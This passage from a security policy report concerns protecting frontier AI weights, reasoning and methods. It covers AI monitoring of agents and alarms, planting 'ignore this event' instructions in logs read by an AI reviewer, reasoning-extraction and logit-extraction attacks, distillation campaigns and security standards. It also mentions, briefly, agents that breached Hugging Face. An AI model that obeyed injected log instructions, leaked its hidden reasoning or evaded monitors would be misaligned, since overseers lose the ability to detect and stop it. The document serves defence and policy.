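A large lab's logs contain far more events than people can read. AI agents helped Hugging Face's staff reconstruct the July attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs to another company.

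OpenAI has since expanded its use of AI to monitor agents' reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and they must pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. OpenAI says this system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though that is easier to claim now that OpenAI knows what to look for.

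To test such a reviewer fairly, a small team could plant simulated thefts in a lab's real access logs without telling whoever set up the reviewer. Some thefts should be slow, like Ding's, and others should use a legitimate employee's permissions. The team would measure how many thefts the reviewer finds, how long it takes and how many false alarms it raises each day. The team should also plant instructions to ignore an event, because attackers can write some of what appears in a log. When OpenAI's tool raised an alarm on 27 June, the test carried on. Better detection will achieve little unless the lab decides in advance who must stop the work after an alarm.

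### Secure access for outside testers

Labs can't solve the contractor problem by excluding outsiders, because they need some of them to test their models. After the July incident, OpenAI brought in METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to assess the models' behaviour independently. Other testers need access before a model is released. David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos Preview through the 40 or so companies that Anthropic had chosen, and that a leak was "bound to happen".

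A safer arrangement would give every tester a named account and a hardware key, with permission to use one model until a fixed date. Testers would work on the lab's servers through a remote screen, so that a break-in at their own company would expose less. The lab would also check permission separately for each model, so that someone who guessed a model's location still couldn't access it without permission.

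A lab could find out within days whether it has the weakness Bloomberg described. It would give a trusted tester an ordinary contractor's account and a list of the lab's past naming conventions, then ask the tester to reach as many unreleased models as possible. Protecting testers' privacy is harder, because a lab that reads everything they type can learn what they are looking for before they publish. The lab might address this by encrypting the detailed logs so that it and the testing organisation can only open them together. On its own, the lab would see only enough to spot misuse.

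## Copying a model without taking its weights

A customer with a valid account can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it questions and training another model on the answers, which is called distillation. An egress limit doesn't prevent this, because the service is meant to send out answers. Much more rarely, an outsider can calculate some of the model's weights from the answers. The methods used to build a model are even harder to protect, because a researcher can remember them.

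### Calculating real weights from outside

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two commercial models through their public interfaces. This layer turns a model's internal values into a score for every token.

Suppose the layer took in only two internal values and produced scores for five tokens. For any question, the five scores would be a mixture of the same two patterns. An outsider who collected enough sets of scores could count the patterns to learn how many values the layer takes in. They could then work out the layer's weights, except for an unknown mixing of those inputs. A real layer has thousands of inputs, but the algebra is the same.

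OpenAI's interface showed only the probabilities of the most likely tokens, but it let customers raise the score of any token, so the team could raise each one in turn until its probability appeared. For less than $20 in queries, they recovered the whole layer of OpenAI's small Ada and Babbage models. They estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

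The last layer is a small part of a large model. In GPT-3, whose dimensions OpenAI published, it contains about 618 million of the model's 175 billion weights, or 0.35%. The layers before it are much harder to separate, and nobody appears to have recovered a whole frontier model this way.

### What distillation transfers

Distillation can target particular skills, as the American think tank CNAS (2026) points out. A developer chooses a skill, such as fixing software, and collects thousands of answers from a stronger model, called the teacher. The developer then trains its own model, the student, to predict those answers token by token. It can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts and reward the student for high grades. Labs routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and some sell tools that let customers do the same.

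People disagree about how much of a model's ability can be copied by training on its answers. MindStudio, a company that sells AI tools, argues that true distillation requires the teacher model's probabilities for every possible token, which commercial interfaces hide. On this view, training on finished answers transfers style and tone but not underlying ability. Early experiments gave this view some support. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers sounded like ChatGPT but gained little on tasks the answers didn't cover.

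Later results make the general claim hard to defend. In its 2025 paper on the R1 model, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 of R1's outputs, including the full reasoning. The trained model scored 72.6% on a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 47.0% when DeepSeek trained the same open model by trial and error instead. Finished text can therefore transfer a great deal of ability if it includes the reasoning and the model being trained is already capable.

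The student may not inherit the teacher's safeguards. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes several leading labs, warns that copying abilities without the safety measures raises the risk of misuse. It adds that the result depends partly on how many answers the distiller can collect and how much computing power it has for training.

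### The campaigns that labs have reported

OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. Much more detail followed in 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Google complained of a large attempt to clone Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. In September OpenAI described a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) gives the figures.

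| Who reported it | Who they accused | Volume | What the distiller wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek | More than 150,000 exchanges | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to political questions that would pass censorship |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million exchanges | Agent skills, coding, computer use and vision |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | MiniMax | More than 13 million exchanges | Coding agents and tool use |
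| Google, February 2026 | Unnamed companies and researchers | More than 100,000 requests in one campaign | A cheap copy of Gemini's abilities |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | People working for Moonshot, for a "core cluster" of the activity | 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July; 15,000 users by 28 July | Hidden reasoning |

*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic also accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models, from 22 April to 5 June.

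These campaigns are hard to spot partly because the average account's use looks ordinary. Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, and OpenAI's average four prompts per user over the two days. A limit on each account would not have stopped either campaign.

Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in its attributions. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with its product plans. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. OpenAI gave no technical evidence for naming Moonshot and told CyberScoop that it was withholding further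 details for security reasons.

In September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which calls distillation "the core" of six Chinese companies' development strategy. The advisory's dates can't be right as written. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 came out after that period, and R1 itself was released in January 2025. The agencies may have merged several campaigns into one list.

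### Theft, or a breach of terms

China's Commerce Ministry rejects the accusations. In a statement that Georgetown University's CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry said the accusations lacked evidence and legal backing, and that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. It also pointed to the very short gap between American and Chinese model releases.

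Moonshot released Kimi K3, the model at the centre of the dispute, on 16 July 2026, only about five weeks after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which the agencies say supplied a significant amount of K3's training data. Five weeks is too short to build such a model from nothing, but it could be enough for a last stage of training on another model's answers. OpenAI's evidence is inconclusive because most of the activity it described in July came after K3's release and so can't have contributed much to that model. In the week after the release, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

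MindStudio accepts that the 16 million exchanges show breaches of Anthropic's terms of service, but not that any ability moved from one model to another. That is a fair reading of the numbers alone, which measure how much text left Anthropic. Nobody outside the accused companies knows how much their models improved as a result. *In Defense of Open Models* (2026), from the market research firm IDC, argues that unauthorised distillation doesn't justify restricting models whose weights anyone can download.

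Anthropic also has a policy interest in the answer, because it supports limits on chip exports to China and argues that distillation explains much of the progress that critics cite as proof that those limits have failed. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued that distilled models' abilities may not hold up as labs get better at detecting and limiting distillation.

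### Hiding the reasoning

Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Most labs now show customers only a summary of it and no longer reveal the full list of token probabilities. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that, in a test by OpenAI, student models trained on the exact reasoning did better at coding and defensive security than those trained on summaries.

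OpenAI's interface gives the customer's software an encrypted copy of the model's reasoning, which the software sends back with the next message so the model can continue its work. In July the distillers copied this encrypted text into a new conversation and asked the model to decrypt it and write it out, which it did. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* stresses that they did not break the encryption itself.

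OpenAI has since fixed that flaw. Its interface now ties the reasoning to the conversation that produced it, and discards the reasoning if someone edits an earlier message. Filters also check whether the model is leaking its reasoning into the instructions it sends to other software. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. At those rates, a distiller would need about 50 million attempts to collect 100,000 pieces of reasoning, up from about 185,000. Real attackers will look for methods that OpenAI didn't test, so the true improvement is probably smaller.

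A distiller can also work without the model's original reasoning. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This reconstruction might differ from the reasoning the model used and still be useful for training.

O'Shei objects that hiding a model's reasoning also hurts honest customers, who pay for it and need it to supervise AI agents because mistakes often appear there first. A lab could let customers with a verified need read the reasoning on the lab's own servers, without an easy way to export it in bulk.

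### Finding the accounts that belong together

Labs search for connections between accounts because each account looks ordinary on its own. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. Tens of thousands of near-identical prompts about one narrow skill are another sign of copying. The three agencies also advise labs to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance.

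Bans alone don't end a distillation campaign, because resellers run large networks of accounts. One network that Anthropic found had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with other customers' requests. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security. Anthropic has therefore tightened identity checks for students, security researchers and start-ups, because distillers exploited the programmes for these groups most. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes another method, buying conversations from real customers, which identity checks can't prevent.

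Even an accurate detector would flag many honest customers. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, and 24,000 of them are fraudulent accounts used for distillation. A detector that catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags one honest account in 1,000 would flag 21,600 fraudulent accounts and about 10,000 honest ones. Nearly a third of the flagged accounts would be honest. Anthropic's disclosure gives no error rate for its detectors, so outsiders can't tell how realistic this example is. Labs should at least offer an appeal, and slow a suspicious account down before banning it.

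### Spoiled answers and watermarks

Labs can also make their models' answers less useful for training. The agencies recommend that labs "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. This is riskier than a ban, because a customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing it. It also may not fool distillers for long, since the agencies report that distillers already test the quality of the answers they collect.

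Researchers are working on both problems. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) criticises the leading earlier methods for making the teacher model much worse as well as the student, and proposes rewriting the teacher's reasoning before customers see it. In *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues look for changes to the reasoning that hinder a student and are hard to detect.

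A watermark could help prove distillation, though it doesn't stop it. The lab adds a slight pattern to its model's answers that a student model will pick up, then tests a suspect model for the same pattern. For example, the lab might make its model use one of two interchangeable words 60% of the time in certain sentences, where other models use each word equally often. In 1,000 test sentences, a student that had fully learned the pattern would use that word about 600 times. An unrelated model would use it at least 575 times only about once in a million tests.

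Real cases are less clear. *Trace Rewriting* notes that most watermarks of this kind raise enough false alarms that an accused company could plausibly deny copying. The company could also say that its model learned the habit from AI-written text on the web, which may well be true. A convincing test would therefore have to include models trained on such text but not on answers taken directly from the lab.

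| Defence | What the evidence shows | Cost to honest users | How a distiller might get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the reasoning | OpenAI's extraction rate fell from 54.0% to 0.2% | Agents are harder to supervise | Ask the model to write new reasoning |
| Link accounts | Anthropic caught one campaign before the student's release | Wrongful bans | Use more resellers |
| Check identities | No published measurement | Less privacy and slower sign-up | Buy real customers' conversations |
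| Alter answers | Many earlier methods also harmed the teacher | Worse answers without warning | Test quality and discard bad data |
| Watermark answers | Most methods raise too many false alarms | Small changes in wording | Paraphrase the answers |

### Secrets small enough to say aloud

Distillation copies what a model can do without revealing how the lab built it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published in July 2026, deals with that knowledge. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define "algorithmic insights" as new techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper, whether they apply to training, later refinement or running the finished model. They cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a lab whose methods were two years ahead of a rival's could build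 an equally capable model with an eighth of the computing power the rival would need.

Egress limits don't help here, because a method can be described in very little data. A 2,000-word explanation of a training technique takes up about 12 kilobytes, which could leave in six seconds under the strictest cap considered earlier, 170 megabytes a day. An employee could also explain the technique in conversation. Experts at RAND's workshop pointed out that the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Even knowing which ideas failed is valuable, because a rival can then skip those experiments.

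The RAND team lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories that the 2024 report used for weights. Six are new, including former employees, conversations designed to draw out secrets, and someone reading a screen over a researcher's shoulder. The experts worried most about people. They thought even amateurs could exploit several routes, such as exposed passwords and departing staff, because these depend on the lab's mistakes rather than the attacker's skill. A thief who steals the weights may learn some of the methods from them, so a lab has to protect its weights first.

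The five insight security levels match RAND's five classes of attacker, and each adds to the one below.

| Level | Examples of what it adds | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Private AI systems for internal tests; intrusion alarms | Minimal |
| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive work only with teams that need it; exit procedures for leavers | Minimal |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments; labelled and tracked documents; no personal devices for AI research | Noticeable |
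| ISL4 | Separate encryption for each compartment; publication reviews; strict travel rules | Changes how the organisation works |
| ISL5 | Nobody in more than one top compartment; no remote work on the methods; possibly living quarters on site | Security comes before availability and convenience |

The levels are a considered judgement, not a test result. RAND consulted 20 experts, mostly in security and intelligence, and only one listed AI research as an area of expertise. The experts agreed on the basic measures but disagreed sharply about those that would slow work down. Most people with intelligence backgrounds thought shielded rooms were essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted the rooms were worth the money.

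### What secrecy costs research

A compartment is a group of people who may know about one project and discuss it only with each other. If 1,000 researchers can all talk freely, there are 499,500 possible pairs. Dividing them into ten compartments of 100 leaves 49,500, which rules out 90% of the conversations in which one person might solve another's problem. In return, a disloyal employee learns about one project instead of ten. Compartments hinder research most when a method combines ideas from several teams, and RAND singles out the rule against working in two top compartments as particularly difficult for AI research.

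Document controls address thefts like Linwei Ding's. At ISL3, every sensitive document carries a label, and the computer uses it to restrict where the file can go. ISL4 adds the "canary trap", in which each reader gets a slightly different version, so that a leaked copy identifies its source. Harmless differences in wording would be safer than false details such as wrong numbers, which could mislead honest colleagues.

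AI assistants can undermine these controls. An assistant that has read the whole codebase might reveal a secret from another compartment when it answers a researcher's question. A lab that trains a public model on its own internal documents runs a larger risk, because a customer could extract a method by asking the model for it. RAND's ISL2 therefore limits the use of sensitive methods as training data, and ISL4 bans AI coding assistants that don't run locally.

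Publication rules are harder to judge. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which methods labs should keep secret, and accept that publishing some of them advances science. A review before publication could hold back a paper that would help other labs make their models safer. It could also drive away researchers who want public credit, and they would take what they know with them. Reviewers should need a specific reason to block a paper and should have a deadline for deciding.

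### Projects for the interface and the laboratory

One lab may miss a network that sends four prompts from each account, but five labs pooling their data may spot it easily. OpenAI has shared details of the July campaign with groups including the Frontier Model Forum, and says other companies' models have the same weakness. The Slop News reports that the labs are unsure how much they can share under antitrust rules. The White House promised in April to help companies coordinate, though Lawfare found the planned measures underwhelming.

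In a pilot, labs could compare payment details and prompt templates without revealing ordinary customers. Simple hashes aren't enough, because someone can hash every possible internet address and look for matches. The labs would need a cryptographic method that reveals only the entries they have in common. They could run the pilot on last year's records and count how many known campaigns they would have found earlier and how many honest customers they would have flagged.

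**How much ability a given volume of answers transfers.** No lab appears to have published a curve that shows what 150,000 or 13 million answers are worth. A small team could use open models as teacher and student, and train the student on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million answers. The results would be easy to compare as a share of the gap:

share closed = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

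If the student improves from 40% to 55% and the teacher scores 70%, distillation has closed half the gap. The team should repeat the test with final answers only, with summaries of the reasoning, and with the full reasoning, and should also test skills that the answers didn't cover. Labs would then know how many answers a distiller needs and could set their alarms below that number. They could also judge whether hiding the reasoning protects the model enough to justify what customers lose.

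**Ranking methods by how much protection they deserve.** RAND lists properties that affect how easily a method leaks, such as its size and how many people need it, and properties that affect its value, such as how long it will stay useful. A lab could rank its methods by filling out a short form on these properties for each project. To check the ranking, it could ask researchers to predict which of its secret methods other groups will publish within a year, and later compare the predictions with what was published. If most of the secrets appear elsewhere within months, the lab could drop many of its restrictions and concentrate on protecting the few secrets that last longer.

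**Research tools that record who opens sensitive results.** Most labs keep experiments in a shared system where staff can search for results. A new version would show each person only the results of their own projects, let them request other results by giving a reason, and record what they open. It would apply the same limits to any AI assistant working for that person. A trial should measure how long researchers wait for access, how often they give up, and how many planted thefts can be detected from the log. If the waits are long, people will share results in chat messages, which the tool doesn't record.

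## Testing a lab's security and setting standards for it

Most of what the public knows about a lab's defences comes from the lab itself. A rare exception is the *Financial Times* article *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), published on 4 December 2026. Two people familiar with the reviews put both companies at or just below SL3, too low to stop skilled government hackers. That fits Anthropic's own statements about its defences. But the reviews do not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers attacked the labs' systems or only read their policies.

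### What each kind of test can show

In a penetration test, a lab hires specialists to spend perhaps two weeks looking for flaws in a system and list what they find. The test is good at finding mistakes in that system, but it misses any route outside the agreed scope, such as a supplier or a forgotten backup. A bug-hunting programme lets many more people search, usually for a reward. In September, Rao (2026) reported in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that someone in one such programme had used Claude to break into ChatGPT.

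A red-team exercise sets a goal, such as stealing the model's weights, and lets the attackers choose how to reach it. It can last months, and most of the lab's staff don't know about it, so it tests how long they take to notice an attack. But a red team can't bribe or threaten employees, and it seldom has the stock of unknown software flaws that a state has.

If the attackers fail, that proves less than it seems to. Suppose *n* independent attempts all fail. With 95% confidence, the chance that a similar attempt would succeed is no higher than:

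1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This limit is 95% after one failed attempt, which is almost uninformative. It falls to 26% after ten failed attempts and about 10% after thirty. It applies only to attackers about as good as the testers.

In a trial exfiltration, engineers put a dummy file on an inference server and try to get it out. This tests the egress limit and the alarms directly, but the result can be misleading if the file is made of random numbers, which can't be compressed the way real weights can. Suppose the dummy is 1 terabyte, the cap is 1 terabyte a day, and staff stop the transfer after six hours. Only a quarter of the file has left, but a thief who had first shrunk 1 terabyte of real weights to a sixteenth of their size would already have finished.

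Decoy weights are fake model files that raise an alarm when anyone opens them. If a lab hides one real model among nine convincing decoys, an intruder who picks a file at random has a 90% chance of opening a decoy first. An employee who knows where the real file is has no reason to open a decoy.

An audit checks the lab against a list of controls. Auditors read documents, interview staff and sample records, so they can cover routine but important details that attackers may never reach, such as whether former employees still have accounts. However, a lab can have a control in place that does little to protect it. For example, one item in RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* tells organisations to restrict access to weights according to people's roles and privileges, but a lab could pass whether ten people have the right role or 500 do.

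Outside testers and auditors also need access, which creates a new risk. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, drew up a matrix that compares kinds of access with the risks they bring.

### The dispute over Anthropic's standard

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, accused Anthropic of probably breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks. The policy required Anthropic's most capable models to meet what it called the ASL-3 Security Standard. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued as follows:

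1. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude in many regions, so a large number of their ordinary data centres must hold copies of the weights.
2. A senior executive at one of these companies could order a corporate espionage team to take the weights. The company controls the building and the access logs, so it could hide what the team did.
3. A competent team with unlimited physical access could get the weights out of a running server. Anthropic's own paper with Pattern Labs asks for protections that most data centres don't have.
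4. The policy promises protection against corporate espionage teams, so Anthropic is not keeping it.

Under the policy, Anthropic would check whether it was "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers included "corporate espionage teams" and "internal employees". The policy excluded states that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and sophisticated insiders, meaning those who had lasting access to "systems that process model weights" or could request temporary access. The wording Habryka quoted didn't specify whether an insider had to work for Anthropic.

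Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. Clinton could not discuss specific partnerships. Habryka then asked whether this meant that no partner could extract the weights, even with an executive's help. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered that a 14 May policy update, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

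Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was outside the policy. He pointed to a definition of insider threats from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that seemed to include people outside the company. He also doubted that a partner's executives would approve such a theft, and was mainly worried about terrorists acting alone or in small groups.

Habryka objected that this reading would exclude some 2,000 to 3,000 people from the policy, when most readers would expect 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that "insider" was meant for people with authorised access to the weights, which thousands of people at the partners did not have. Under that definition, the policy still has to protect against everyone else who can reach the machines. Karnofsky guessed that those people would find it quite difficult to take the weights, but wasn't confident.

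Habryka's reading fits the text better, since the policy lists "internal employees" and has separate rules for partners' environments. But this doesn't show that anyone at a data centre could steal the weights. The TEE.fail attack, published a month earlier, reached a processor's memory but not an accelerator's. Habryka estimated a chance of about 6% that one of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk in the next year. Habryka did not consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless, but objected that the policy's wording should match its meaning. Karnofsky promised to push for clearer wording.

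A written definition of "insider" would make clear what Anthropic had promised, but it would take a test to find out whether the weights were safe. An outside team could be given a technician's badge at one partner's site, a manager's cooperation and a normal server loaded with dummy weights, then try to read the weights and take them away. Anthropic could also publish how many of its partners' employees can touch or log in to the servers that hold its weights, and who controls the access logs. Publishing this information would not reveal how the defences work.

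Anthropic has since rewritten the policy several times, and version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, according to its policy page. The company had once committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic now argues some of its old commitments only make sense under certain conditions. A company may have good reasons to change its own rules, but customers and governments can't rely on those rules as they could on an outside standard.

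### What general standards miss

Data centres already have security standards, and auditors can certify a company against some of them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared several widely used standards, including ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, with the needs of a data centre that trains frontier models. It found them effective for the ordinary business computing they were written for, but identified six gaps, three of which concern management networks, firmware from a small number of suppliers, and stray radio signals.

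The other three are more specific to training:

- **Traffic inside the cluster.** The usual standards concentrate on traffic that enters or leaves a data centre, where security equipment can inspect it. During training, most data moves between accelerators, on links with no point at which to inspect it.
- **Checkpoints.** These are the snapshots from which a lab restarts a training run after a failure. Each is also a portable copy of the model, and existing standards don't say enough about who may open or change one.
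- **Response.** An ordinary company can disconnect a suspicious server while it investigates. A lab that does this may lose expensive computing time, which gives it a reason to hesitate.

The analysis covers only training centres that one company owns and uses alone, so it doesn't address the shared cloud data centres in Habryka's argument.

### How an overlay works

The foundation recommends adapting existing standards through overlays rather than starting again. SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, is written for all kinds of organisations, so many of its controls contain blanks. NIST explains that an overlay can select controls, modify them, add guidance and fill in the blanks. The SL5 draft does this with control PE-3(8), which concerns double entry doors:

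| Layer | What it says |
|---|---|
| NIST's control | Use double entry doors at [locations the organisation chooses] |
| Value in the SL5 draft | Every entrance to and exit from a Red Zone |
| Guidance in the SL5 draft | Doors that can't both be open, more than one proof of identity, and sensors that detect someone following another person in |

A lab that already follows the catalogue can immediately see what SL5 would add, and an auditor can check the result by walking around the building.

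Thiergart and colleagues leave other blanks for each lab to fill in. Control AC-3(2), for example, requires two people to approve certain commands, and the lab decides which ones, with an emphasis on the covered models and their keys. A lab could technically comply with a very short list, so the auditor has to judge the list as well as check that the approval system works. The draft is a partial overlay, and a complete version will build on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information.

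### Standards under construction

IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* proposed that NIST work with other government agencies to write a standard for AI data centres. The US government's AI Action Plan also called for new technical standards, and in July 2026 NIST published a first draft of groundwork for them. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) starts from NIST's earlier work on scientific supercomputers. It divides a data centre into four zones, for computing, storage, access and management, and examines how AI changes the risks in each.

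The access zone changes most, because a supercomputer serves researchers with accounts, while an AI data centre may answer requests from the public through a gateway. Guo and Tomlinson want operators to log requests and answers there, partly to detect distillation, and to monitor the gateway closely because so much traffic passes through it. They also recommend human approval before a model goes into service, and hardware that can prove what software it is running.

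The draft is more useful as a checklist of problems than as a standard. It mentions that some high-security data centres could limit the rate of incoming and outgoing data, but gives no rate or method. It names industrial spies and state-sponsored attackers without specifying which each measure should stop. It covers only the computing environment, and leaves buildings, power and cooling equipment, staff and the supply chain to a companion effort. Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge that AI data centres lack established security standards. The public could comment on the draft until 25 September.

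RAND is working on a standard for SL3. Jair Aguirre of RAND presented it at the July workshop where Thiergart presented the SL5 overlay, according to NIST's agenda. RAND does not appear to have published the text. The SL3 standard could matter more than the SL5 overlay in the near term, because the two leading labs are only now reaching SL3, if the *Financial Times*' sources are right.

Two other documents are for a much wider audience. ETSI, a European standards organisation, has published baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, organised around 13 principles covering design to retirement. RAND's *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) is a guide for organisations that use AI, with a tool for assessing risks. It isn't meant to replace compliance frameworks or expert advice.

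| Document | Scope | Attacker it is designed for | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-239, draft | Computing environment of AI data centres | No single level | Voluntary for companies |
| RAND SL3 standard, in preparation | Protection of weights at SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | None yet |
| SL5 overlay, draft | Networks, buildings, chips, staff and suppliers | Top-priority state operations (OC5) | Voluntary |
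| ETSI baseline | AI models and systems in general | No single level | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |
| RAND AI security guide | Organisations that build or use AI systems | The user's own risk assessment | Advice |

No document in the table covers SL4. A lab that has reached SL3 would have to work out its next steps from RAND's 2024 report and the more demanding SL5 draft.

Voluntary standards also let some labs spend less on security than others, which Nevo argues puts the labs that spend heavily at a commercial disadvantage. A separate RAND study of how to govern lab security warns that compulsory standards, if very strict, could slow innovation and shut out small firms. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) calls for the US government to treat the labs' security as a national responsibility instead of a private business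 decision.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the main laws on frontier AI require labs to protect weights but leave most of the details to the labs.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Companies can sign the accompanying voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories state which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state, and then choose measures to match. The code exempts a model if a more capable one is already available for anyone to download. It gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights.

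California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer or modification. The law doesn't set a minimum level of security. Developers must report a theft of weights only if it results in death or injury, so a government could quietly copy a model without triggering that duty.

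Two more state laws take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers to publish a safety framework and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Nee writes in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* that Illinois will require safeguards against weights being stolen, tampered with or accessed without authorisation.

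An example framework from METR (2025) marks which of its parts come from the EU code, California's law or neither. It sets the goals of SL3 as the minimum for security. The framework is meant for labs to copy and has no legal force, but it shows how a company could turn a duty to describe its security into a promise that someone can test.

### Three projects

The first project is a public method for testing exfiltration. It would specify a dummy file, a time limit and several starting positions, such as a contractor's account, an administrator's account on an inference server and a technician's badge at a partner's data centre. Testers would record how much data left, how long the first alarm took and how long staff took to stop the transfer. Staff response time matters because OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alarm in June 2026. The method should count the model as lost once enough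 data has left to make up a compressed copy. Labs could then publish comparable results without describing their defences. Some labs would design their systems to pass the test, so the testers should change the route each year.

The second is to map complete attacks at SL3 and SL4. RAND's 2024 report scored attack vectors one at a time, but a theft usually takes several steps. Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of stealing a password, then a 40% chance of reaching the servers, a 50% chance of reading the weights and a 50% chance of getting them out unnoticed. The whole attack succeeds 6% of the time, but ten independent attempts give a 46% chance of at least one success. Halving the chance of any one step halves the chance of the whole attack, so the lab can start with whichever step is cheapest to improve.

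The map also has to show what the steps have in common. If the same password opens the servers and the egress equipment, the attacker needs only one success when the calculation is based on two. A small team could draw the first maps from published breaches and ask red teams to correct them. Only labs and trusted testers should have the detailed versions, since those maps would also help a thief.

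The third is a confidential system for labs to share incident reports with each other. Legal reporting duties may not cover attempted thefts, near misses or controls that failed without causing harm, but other labs could learn from all of them. US aviation has long had a similar system. NASA, not the regulator, collects reports of near misses from pilots and removes the pilots' names. A neutral organisation could do the same for labs and send them all a description of each attack and the control that failed.

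The labs would first have to agree on what to report. The Foundation for American Innovation found no common vocabulary for events such as the theft of weights or tampering with a checkpoint. Two or three labs could start by each writing up five old incidents on the same short form, then checking whether the other labs had the same weaknesses. With so few frontier labs, readers might guess which one had sent a report, so the organisation collecting the reports should wait until it has several similar cases before sharing details, unless the danger is immediate.

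## What to do first, and who is there to do it

No lab has enough people to start every project at once. Several groups have proposed an order, and they disagree mainly about whether to begin with projects a lab can finish within a year or with those that take so long they have to start now.

### What a lab can do in a year

RAND (2024) gave frontier labs eight urgent priorities, which the labs had not yet carried out fully:

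1. Write a security plan that covers the full range of threats to the weights.
2. Move all copies of the weights to a small number of monitored systems.
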